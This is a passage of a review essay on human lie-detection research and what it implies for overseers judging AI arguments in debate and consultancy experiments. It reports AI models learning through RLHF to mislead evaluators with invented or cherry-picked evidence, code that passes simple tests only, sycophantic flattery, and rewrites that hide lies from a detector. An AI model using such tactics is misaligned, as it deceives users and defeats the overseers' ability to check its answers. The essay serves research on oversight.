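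The match of 0.93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three figures, which come from different sets of studies. If the two formulas' errors are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The accuracy figure of 0.21 is also about twice what a d′ of 0.20 would imply, and a lower figure would lower the match. The wrong-cue explanation may therefore account for more of the problem than the equation suggests. But the comparisons of individual cues, which don't depend on the equation, also favour the weak-cue explanation.

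### What a formula can do with several cues

Combining several weak cues might detect lies better than relying on one. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), Hartwig and Bond pooled data on 144 groups of speakers, more than 9,000 people in all, for whom researchers had used a formula to predict lying from at least two cues. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with whether the speakers were lying. That figure overstates the formulas' accuracy, because researchers tested each formula on the same statements they had used to fit it. For new statements of the same kind, Hartwig and Bond estimated a correlation of 0.42, which corresponds to classifying about 68% correctly.

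A formula of this kind separates lies from truths much better than the average person does, with a d′ of 0.93 compared with about 0.20. But the earlier example, where one statement in ten was a lie and half of the accusations had to be correct, required a d′ of 1.55. At 0.93, about a quarter of the accusations would be correct.

The formulas do better than people partly because they have an easier task. A researcher builds one from many lies and truths told in similar circumstances, already knowing which are which. The formula can then weight each cue by how well it separates that kind of lie from the truth, and it applies the same weights every time. A judge in an experiment usually gets no answers to learn from and has to turn conflicting impressions into a verdict on the spot. An overseer who faces a new kind of question is in the same position, because nobody has yet collected labelled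 examples of it.

The formulas used between 2 and 255 cues, and the number made no difference to how well they worked. The best single cue in each study had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, not far below the 0.52 for all the cues together, though choosing the best cue after the fact also inflates the 0.43.

The formulas' accuracy also stayed close to 68% for students and other people, for lies about feelings and lies about facts, and for highly motivated and unmotivated speakers. The last result seems to conflict with the finding of DePaulo and colleagues that motivation strengthens the cues. However, only 16 of the 144 groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Hartwig and Bond suggest, much as Bond and DePaulo did, that pressure affects honest speakers as much as liars.

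### How much training adds

If judges already weigh cues roughly as they should, teaching them about cues should help little. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments comparing trained and untrained judges, with 3,614 people in all. Training improved accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

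Judges in these experiments assessed about 20 statements each, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A gain of 0.33 standard deviations is therefore worth roughly four points, which would raise the average judge from 54% to 58%. Published experiments found larger gains (0.37) than unpublished ones (0.20), so the true average may be lower.

The content of the training made a considerable difference:

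| What judges learned | Number of experiments | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Bodily and vocal cues | 10 | 0.28 |
| A mixture of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |

Programmes of the last kind taught judges to look for features such as logical order, sensory detail, reported conversation and spontaneous corrections. By the same rough conversion, a gain of 0.65 would bring judges to about 61%, halfway from unaided judgment to the 68% that formulas reach. These programmes worked best, which fits the evidence that most of the better cues are in the story. Training in vocal cues alone had no measurable effect. A commercial tool that teaches people to recognise fleeting facial expressions had no measurable effect either. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal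 and colleagues gave it to some of their 90 participants, who judged videos no better than the rest.

Training that lasted less than about 20 minutes had no effect on average, while longer programmes produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5. Written instructions helped, but a lecture or video alone did not. Judges who knew in advance what share of the statements were lies gained about twice as much as judges who didn't (0.45 against 0.22), but an overseer would rarely know this. The experiments differed in several ways at once, so none of these comparisons isolates a single cause.

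Training may help partly by making judges try harder, but this probably explains little of the 0.65 gain. Hartwig and Bond suspect that any training increases effort, and they describe an experiment in which training in useless cues also helped slightly. But when Hauch and colleagues pooled five tests of useless training or false feedback, the average gain was only 0.15, small enough to be due to chance, and it fell almost to zero when they left out one unusual result.

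### Better detection or more suspicion

Training can raise the number of lies that judges catch simply by making them more suspicious. In 2002, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin, psychologists who study police interrogation, used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from bias in a small set of earlier studies, four on professional experience and two on training. Neither experience nor training made people better at distinguishing lies from truths, but both made them more likely to call a speaker a liar, a tendency Meissner and Kassin named investigator bias.

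Hauch and colleagues point out that other researchers have looked for investigator bias and not found it. The experts in Bond and DePaulo's review still judged more than half of the statements true. The bias may therefore depend on the kind of case or on how the investigators learned their job.

Judges who become more suspicious misjudge more truths, so we can distinguish real improvement from added suspicion only in experiments that report lies and truths separately, as 11 of the 30 did. In those 11, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left the detection of truths almost unchanged (0.06). The table below converts these gains into rough percentages by adding them to the average untrained judge's scores. It assumes that each judge sees ten lies and ten truths and that scores differ only by chance.

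| Judge | Lies caught | Truths believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 61% | 0.2 |
| Untrained but more suspicious | 54% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Trained, average of the 11 experiments | 54% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Trained to look for signs of lying | 56% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Trained to look for signs of honesty | 51% | 73% | 0.6 |

Trained judges caught 54% of lies and believed 62% of truths. If training had only made them more suspicious, they would have believed only 54% of truths when catching that many lies. So sensitivity seems to have improved on average, perhaps to double its untrained level, but it is still less than half of the 0.93 that formulas achieve.

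Results varied widely around this average. Training made judges significantly worse at recognising truths in three of the 11 experiments and better in six. Much of this depends on what the judges were looking for. Those who learned signs of lying got better only at catching lies, while those who learned signs of honesty improved mainly at recognising truths. Some of that improvement is bias, as Jaume Masip and colleagues showed in 2009 by teaching people useless cues. People who thought they had learned signs of lying called more speakers liars, and those who thought they had learned signs of honesty called more speakers honest.

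It is therefore hard to say how much of the apparent benefit of verbal-cue training is real. Every programme that taught signs of honesty used verbal cues, so Hauch and colleagues could not separate the effect of the cues from the effect of looking for honesty. They also could not measure bias directly, because most experiments had not reported how often judges gave each verdict.

Even training in a single method can have opposite effects. Two experiments tested the Reid technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States that includes advice on spotting liars. In the experiment with mock crimes, trained judges were 0.67 standard deviations less accurate than untrained ones. In the other, which used interviews from real thefts, they were 1.26 standard deviations more accurate. An organisation that trained its overseers would therefore have to test them afterwards on the kind of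 material they would judge, counting mistaken accusations as well as lies caught.

### Judging by level of detail alone

Many training programmes give judges a long list of cues. One credibility scale has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn, and a $900 million US programme for screening airport passengers had 92. Verschuere and colleagues instead asked people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was, meaning how much it said about people, places and times (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

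The lens model gives a reason to think this could work. A judge with a single instruction has no conflicting impressions to reconcile and so should apply the cue more consistently, and the equation suggests that consistency improves accuracy more than better knowledge of cues does. Detail is also one of the stronger cues.

In two of the nine experiments, with 338 participants in total, people read true and false statements. Some used any cues they liked to rate how truthful each statement seemed, and their ratings of truths and lies differed by only 0.06 standard deviations. Others rated only how detailed each statement was, without knowing that any were lies, and rated truths 1.11 standard deviations higher. A third group rated how verifiable the details were and did about as well. The researchers then averaged the ratings of each statement, found the cut-off that best separated truths from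 lies in one experiment, and applied it to the other. The cut-offs for detail classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for the free judgments. These percentages measure the accuracy of many people's pooled ratings, not that of any one judge.

In further experiments, the rule worked with transcripts in another language. It worked about as well when people knew they were supposed to be detecting lies, so knowing this didn't lead them back to their stereotypes. The choice of cue was essential, since people who rated only how much a speaker looked away barely separated liars from truth-tellers.

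The most striking result came from live interviews with 23 honest people and 21 liars. Four interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 and accepted it as true if the score was six or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall. That is well above the 68% for formulas, but with only 44 interviews the true figure could plausibly be between about 65% and 89%. Also, no group of interviewers judged the same people without the rule.

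The last two experiments compared individual judges who used only detail with judges who also used three other verbal cues: emotion, unexpected complications, and admissions of having forgotten something. Judges who used only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others. When the judges also had an explicit cut-off, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. Judges who used detail with an explicit cut-off were right 67% of the time, close to the original result. But judges with four cues were right 64.2% of the time, which cut the advantage from seven points to three, and the statistical evidence for any advantage was weak. Judges who used detail without a cut-off scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-cue group, so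 the earlier result for that version did not replicate.

The experiments give good evidence that judges can be right about two-thirds of the time on this kind of material by focusing on what a person says. The evidence that one cue is better than four is much weaker. The explicit cut-off may matter as much as the number of cues, because with it judges do not have to decide each time how much detail is enough. But a cut-off that suits one kind of statement may not suit another. An honest person who is brief by habit would fail it, and a liar who knew the rule could pass by adding detail.

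These judges are 67% accurate, about the same as the formulas, so further training in the same cues can help only a little. Hartwig and Bond recommend changing the task to make lies easier to detect. For example, an interviewer can ask for the story in reverse order, which is harder for someone who is inventing it, or withhold evidence until the speaker has committed to an account.

### Which cues an AI's text could contain

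A written argument contains no gaze, gesture, posture, pitch or tremor, so lessons about these cues don't help someone judge an AI's text. Losing them makes little difference to detecting human liars. About three in ten of the cues in Hartwig and Bond's 144 groups were visible or vocal, but the formulas worked about equally well whatever mix of cues they used. A chat window can still show pauses, through the time a reply takes. But an AI system's delay may depend on its hardware or the length of its answer, and someone trained to treat hesitation as a sign of lying would probably misread it.

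An AI's written argument can contain all the verbal cues. It may be detailed or vague, orderly or muddled, confident or hedged, and it may include corrections and admissions of ignorance. But these features may not differ between its true and false arguments. Several of them became part of lie-detection training because of a theory that people's memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than their memories of imagined ones. A liar who has no real memory to draw on has to make those details up.

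An AI advocate that argues about a document has no memory of the events in it, whichever answer it defends. In the spaceship example, the advocate for the fuel answer can name the engineer, the deck and the hour as readily as the advocate for the rescue, so counting details would give a judge no reason to prefer the correct side. Admissions of forgetting are also uninformative, because neither advocate has a memory that could fail.

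Plausibility and consistency are more likely to carry over to an AI, because they depend on how an answer fits the facts rather than on how the speaker came to know them. If the tanks were full, the fuel answer must conflict with the story somewhere. But a judge who cannot read the whole story may miss the conflict and have to rely on how plausible the argument sounds. Among human speakers, plausibility influences verdicts far more strongly than it tracks lying (0.47 against 0.11), so a judge who relied on it would sometimes believe a false answer because it sounded more plausible than the true one.

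Apparent competence, the cue that most influences verdicts, comes across easily in writing. It had almost no relation to lying among the human speakers, although that estimate rests on only 90 people. A fluent, well-organised argument from an AI could therefore be equally convincing whether its answer was true or false. If no feature of the text differed between true and false arguments, judges could do no better than chance, whatever their training. To find out whether any feature does differ, researchers would have to measure it in AI arguments known to be true or false, as DePaulo and colleagues did for people.

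## How an AI advocate differs from a human liar

According to theories of deception, lying produces cues because a liar may fear being caught, struggle to invent a story, have few details to put in it, or forget what they said before. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews the main theories of this kind and the signs that each predicts in writing. The theories describe human minds, so their cues may mean little in text from a language model.

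### Fear, effort, detail and memory

A human liar's fear and guilt show mainly in the face and voice, but they may also affect wording. In theory, liars protect themselves by hedging and distance themselves from the lie by saying "I" and "me" less often. Whether or not a language model has anything like fear, how often it hedges or says "I" depends largely on the style its developers trained it to use. A judge who took hedging as a sign of lying might only be noticing a difference in style between models.

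Lying also tends to take more mental effort than telling the truth. The liar has to invent an account and keep it free of contradictions, so the theory predicts shorter, simpler statements. It also predicts fewer words such as "but" and "except", because contrasts are hard to keep track of. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each small piece of text it writes, so a long false argument takes about as much computation as a true one of the same length. Good arguments for a false answer may still be harder to find, so a model that reasons in writing before it replies might need to reason for longer. A judge who reads only the finished argument would not see that extra reasoning.

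The theory about detail depends on personal memories, which an advocate arguing about a document does not have. According to a related theory, liars avoid names, places and times because somebody could check them. But language models sometimes invent such details, including references to articles that do not exist. A precise claim from a model is therefore not in itself a sign of honesty, though the judge can look it up.

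An AI agent reporting on its own work is more like a human witness, because it either ran the test it describes or did not. But software can log everything the agent wrote and every program it ran, and police officers rarely have such a record of what a witness did. The overseer can therefore compare the report with the log and doesn't need to study the report's wording.

Human liars forget what they said last week, whereas a model can reread the whole conversation, up to a length limit, before each reply. This should make it better than a person at keeping a false story consistent within one conversation. Across conversations, the overseer has the advantage, because they can start several copies of the model from the same point and ask each one the same question in different words. The copies can't see each other's answers, so invented details may differ between them. A human suspect, by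 contrast, remembers the first interview and can prepare for the second. However, agreement between copies proves little, because they had the same training and may all make the same mistake.

Information manipulation theory applies almost unchanged to AI advocates. It describes how people mislead by leaving things out, changing the subject or staying vague. These methods do not depend on the liar's feelings or memory, so a model can use them as well as a person can. But to notice an omission, the judge has to know or find out what is missing.

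### Whether lying shows in written text

If human lies left clear traces in writing, it would at least make sense to look for similar traces in AI text. Many computer programs seem to find such traces in human lies. A 2026 meta-analysis by Riccardo Loconte and colleagues found an average accuracy of 74% across 3,653 programs trained to separate lies from truths. But Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that results like these come largely from quirks in how researchers collected the lies. For example, if every lie in a collection is false, a program may learn to recognise falsehoods and miss a lie that happens to be true.

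To test this, they built DEFABEL, a set of collections of arguments that separates lying from factual error. They asked people to write an argument for a given statement and to say whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the sun goes round the earth would be deceiving readers by arguing that the earth goes round the sun. The first collection was in German. The second and third, in German and English, recorded people's beliefs both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had convinced them.

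In all three collections, the usual verbal cues had almost no relation to lying. Detection programs performed near chance, though some had done well on other collections. In the other collections, some cues correlated weakly with lying, but the useful cues changed from one collection to the next. Large language models labelled most of the arguments honest, and bigger models shared this bias. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, the models leaned towards labelling arguments deceptive. Their stated reasons suggest that they treated correct facts and personal opinions as signs of honesty.

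DEFABEL resembles a debate more closely than most lie detection studies do, because its writers argue for a claim rather than recount an experience. It is good evidence that people can argue for something they disbelieve without showing the expected signs of deception. It is less discouraging for an overseer who mainly wants to know whether an answer is right, because the study deliberately separates lying from factual error. In a debate over a question with a right answer, the two are still connected, so the judge can look for the error.

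Most lies also contain a good deal of truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had roughly 1,000 people write two accounts of the same event in their lives, one honest and one partly false. Each false account had a purpose, such as exaggerating past experience to get a job or hiding that the writer had missed a deadline through bad organisation. The writers then marked which parts were lies. About a third of a typical deceptive account was false, and the writer had usually based the false parts on real past experiences. A language model trained on these accounts told honest from partly false ones 64% of the time. A dishonest advocate who quotes real passages to support a wrong answer would produce a similar mixture, perhaps with even less false material.

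### What happens when a model rewrites a lie

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and a language model could disguise a statement. They first trained a detector that classified 78% of new statements correctly. Then they gave people and Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, statements that the detector had classified correctly with high confidence. Each attacker tried to make a lie look true or a truth look like a lie without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's classification after each one. The final analysis covered 223 people's attempts and 278 by the model.

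Llama made 91% of lies pass as true, compared with 53% for people. When the goal was to make truths look like lies, people succeeded with 52% and Llama with only 4%. People added or removed the appropriate cues depending on the goal, which fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that people know more about cues than they can explain. Llama made much the same changes for both goals. It used more sensory language and fewer words about thinking, and both changes made a statement look more honest to the detector.

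Part of this effect seems to come from rewriting alone. When the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the statements without mentioning deception, 35% of lies passed as true after one attempt, compared with 54% when they asked it to disguise the lie. Some of these lies might have passed after any change, because the researchers had chosen only statements on which the detector was very confident.

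The experiment used only one detector and no human judges, and all the lies began as human ones. But it suggests that AI writing can have the features people associate with honest accounts even when it is false. The rule of accepting any account with enough detail worked fairly well on human statements, but a model might easily satisfy it.

### Training on human approval

A human liar gets limited practice and often never finds out whether a lie succeeded, while a model trained on human ratings gets feedback on a very large number of answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed the preference data used to train such models and found that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. Training on those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew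 an update to GPT-4o because the updated model was so flattering that it was unreliable.

Training on human approval can also reward vaguer kinds of dishonesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of its answers that got the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But in a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, and true but misleading statements.

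In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of their answers. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

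These results are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, saw none of the story. Under these conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the story task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

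Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. This reasonably describes some real supervision, but the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary training. The critics agree that optimising for approval gives models a reason to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems. It is still uncertain how strong the effect is when the model and its raters have the information they need. The corrected experiment suggests that supplying this information can make honesty the easier way to earn approval, though that may not help on problems beyond the raters' understanding.

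### How people respond to a single AI advocate

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how well people resist an advocate that deliberately argues for wrong answers. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted by text with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, as in consultancy. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

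| Persuader | Quiz answers correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Quiz answers correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than people, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. Since it did each about half the time, its good and bad advice roughly cancelled out, and the quiz takers it advised averaged about 69% correct, no better than people working alone. By these figures, listening to Claude would help only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, quiz takers were right 57.8% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 75.3% when they worked alone. Both models are now old, and current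 ones may well be more persuasive.

Quiz takers did become warier. Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question. Most of this decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. People who had firmly rejected one of Claude's wrong answers later followed its advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. But they could catch Claude this way only when they were already confident of the right answer. A judge who could not answer any of the questions alone would not get that warning.

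Liu and colleagues also examined what made Claude persuasive. Its messages were about five times as long as people's and used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. In a statistical analysis, these words partly accounted for Claude's advantage, but its lower use of hedges did not. This fits the earlier finding that apparent competence strongly affects whom people believe. However, the link between these words and persuasiveness is only a correlation, and DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

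A persuader can also mislead in a single message. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 true and false news headlines from 1 to 5 for how true they seemed. After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict on it and could change their rating. Some people saw only a label, while others also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

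An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), reports that a false label raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. A deceptive explanation added 0.3 and 0.7 points to these effects. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They were not necessarily better arguments, since an honest explanation may change a rating less simply because it confirms what the person already believes.

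People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive verdicts. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines less when the explanation's reasons did not support its conclusion, so they were responding to the content of the explanation and not only to its presence.

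The earlier version also covered trivia, and it got at least one item wrong. It marked "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The published version covers only the headlines.

### Deference and confirmation bias

In both persuasion experiments, the AI argued for wrong answers because the researchers had arranged it. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, studied a model that was trying to answer correctly and sometimes failed. Over several weeks, 106 people each considered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they chose between two answers in three stages:

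1. They said how probable each answer seemed.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes checking online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so even after doing research, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

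Searching online did not correct their misplaced trust either. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This is a poor reason for confidence in an unfamiliar field, where the contradicting fact may be hard to find or recognise. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions would be likely to help a layperson find the mistake.

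Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and overlook evidence against it, probably also contributed. The participants had some reason to trust GPT-4, since they were not experts and it was right three times out of four. Such trust is still a problem for oversight, because a judge who defers to a model adds no information to the model's answer.

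Free conversation with a model did not solve this problem. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned an older model as they liked before answering. Those who only had the conversation got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. Another possible explanation is that harder questions took longer. On questions about stories, conversation length made no difference.

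### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Some evidence suggests that even a language model is less persuasive when it argues against its own beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each question five times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently despite the rewording. The models then argued for and against their own views, with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had expressed, both in debates and when arguing alone. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

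The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. In 78% to 86% of repeated trials, the judge chose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. If its opinions resembled those of the advocates, which is plausible for models with similar training, then advocates arguing for their own views would often have been arguing for the side the judge already favored. They would have won more often even if arguing against their views did not weaken their arguments.

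In a second comparison, however, another model, GPT-5, rated individual arguments as clearer and more relevant when they went against the views of the model that wrote them. GPT-5 did not know which arguments matched those views. The arguments against the models' views also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side, whereas human liars tend to give fewer details. The models also readily changed sides when they learned that the judge was likely to disagree with them, so their expressed views did little to constrain which side they argued.

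The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether judges would reach the truth more often. Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a model believes what it says, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the advantage is real, it would disappear whenever a model was sincerely mistaken.

### Which human findings carry over

The findings about listeners are better supported than those about liars. People often accept wrong answers from an AI, even when they know it may be wrong and have time or money at stake. Their reasons may differ from those in conversation with a person. One of Recchia's participants sided with the AI because it is usually right. That seems closer to Street's account, in which people judge a doubtful case by what they know of the setting, than to Levine's automatic trust. The evidence that confident language helps an AI persuade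 is weaker because it is correlational.

The findings about cues apply to AI mostly by analogy, because several of the cues are thought to arise from human effort or memory. DEFABEL and the study of partly false accounts show how faint the signs of lying can be in human writing, but neither examined lies written by AI. The statements rewritten by Llama are more direct evidence that AI text can hide such signs, though only from one detector. The gains from training people in verbal cues also apply to AI arguments only by analogy until someone measures them there.

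People average 54% accuracy at detecting lies, and quiz takers were right 55% of the time when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but the similarity is a coincidence. The quiz takers were choosing answers to questions they could partly answer themselves, and nobody asked them whether Claude was lying. They would probably have scored lower on harder questions and higher on easier ones, even if they were equally good at recognising a lie.

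## What human judges gain when a second AI argues back

A judge's readiness to believe helps both sides of a debate equally, so the verdict depends on which advocate seems more honest or which answer seems better supported. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how well the average judge would do on impressions of honesty alone.

Suppose the judge gets an impression of dishonesty from each side and picks the side with the weaker one. In the signal detection model, the two impressions differ by d′ on average. The difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of √2, because it contains the random variation of both sides. The share of correct choices is then

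accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.20 / 1.41) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. The average judge of single statements is right 54% of the time, so being able to compare adds only two points.

The formula assumes that impressions of lies and of truths vary equally, and that the random variation on the two sides is unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful when both advocates are copies of one model. Anything in their shared style that makes them seem honest or shifty affects both, so it cancels out when the judge compares them. If the two impressions had a correlation of 0.5, accuracy would rise to 58%. But the d′ of 0.20 comes from human liars, and an AI's false arguments might show fewer signs of dishonesty.

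A judge who went only by how honest each advocate seemed would need a d′ of about 1.4, seven times the human average, to reach 84% accuracy. Judges in two of the experiments below reached at least 84%, so they must have relied on what the advocates argued and quoted.

### When the judge can search the text

The earliest of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. Writers earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one, so they had good reason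 to mislead.

The judges were 194 online workers who chose between two answers. They had 90 seconds to search the story and read whatever else they had received. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding passages from both sides helped, and the judges scored 72–74%. Adding arguments to the passages did not help further, and they scored 68–72%. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

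The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the other side's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added that step by having ten writers rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. They were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% after the first arguments, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% after the counter-arguments. Judges who had the story and the passages but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong about 17%. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

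Bad writing probably doesn't explain why the judges gained nothing from the honest side's arguments. Two reviewers gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, and they rated those for correct answers higher than those for wrong ones.

### When the judge cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, as in the example of the captain who turns her ship around. Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges, 12 of them students on New York University's debate team. In 91% of debates, the judges first gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they began with almost no idea which was right.

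Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 cases after a debate between two people, and in 74% of 96 cases after a consultancy with one person. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Some questions were ambiguous, and Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who had read the story would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

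Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote that passage. Debate judges made mistakes for other reasons, often several at once. In 46% of their mistakes, the honest advocate had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

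Consultancy was less useful than its 74% accuracy suggests. Under the experiment's scoring rule, a judge who answered 50% and left at once would have scored −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89, but consultancy judges averaged −1.24, so on average they would have done better to say they did not know. Penalties for extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 points of that shortfall, and the rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong.

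When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges of a consultancy were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). It was also a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate.

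Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed in between, so the comparison between people is not well controlled. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, which may be relevant to selecting judges, but picking out top scorers afterwards exaggerates their ability, as it did with the lie detection wizards.

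Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried AI debates again on the same kind of question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. Every debate had three rounds. Each argument could be up to 150 words long in a debate, or 300 when a consultant argued alone. Software marked genuine quotations, as before.

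After five weeks of practice, 21 judges answered 47 new questions. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who can read the whole text score about 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest of these, so readers would probably score higher on them.

Consultancy worked about as well here as it had with GPT-4, while debate worked ten points better. This suggests that AI debates failed in the earlier experiment because the debaters were weak. The debaters could still improve, since the most common reason for a wrong verdict was a poor case for the right answer, usually because the advocate chose its quotations badly.

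Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Irving and colleagues would predict the first result if lies are harder to tell than to refute. But choosing the best of 16 drafts optimizes an advocate much less than training does, and long training might produce judge hacking. The models also came from companies that train them to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model willing to deceive might defend wrong answers more effectively.

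### Claims on which the judge already has a view

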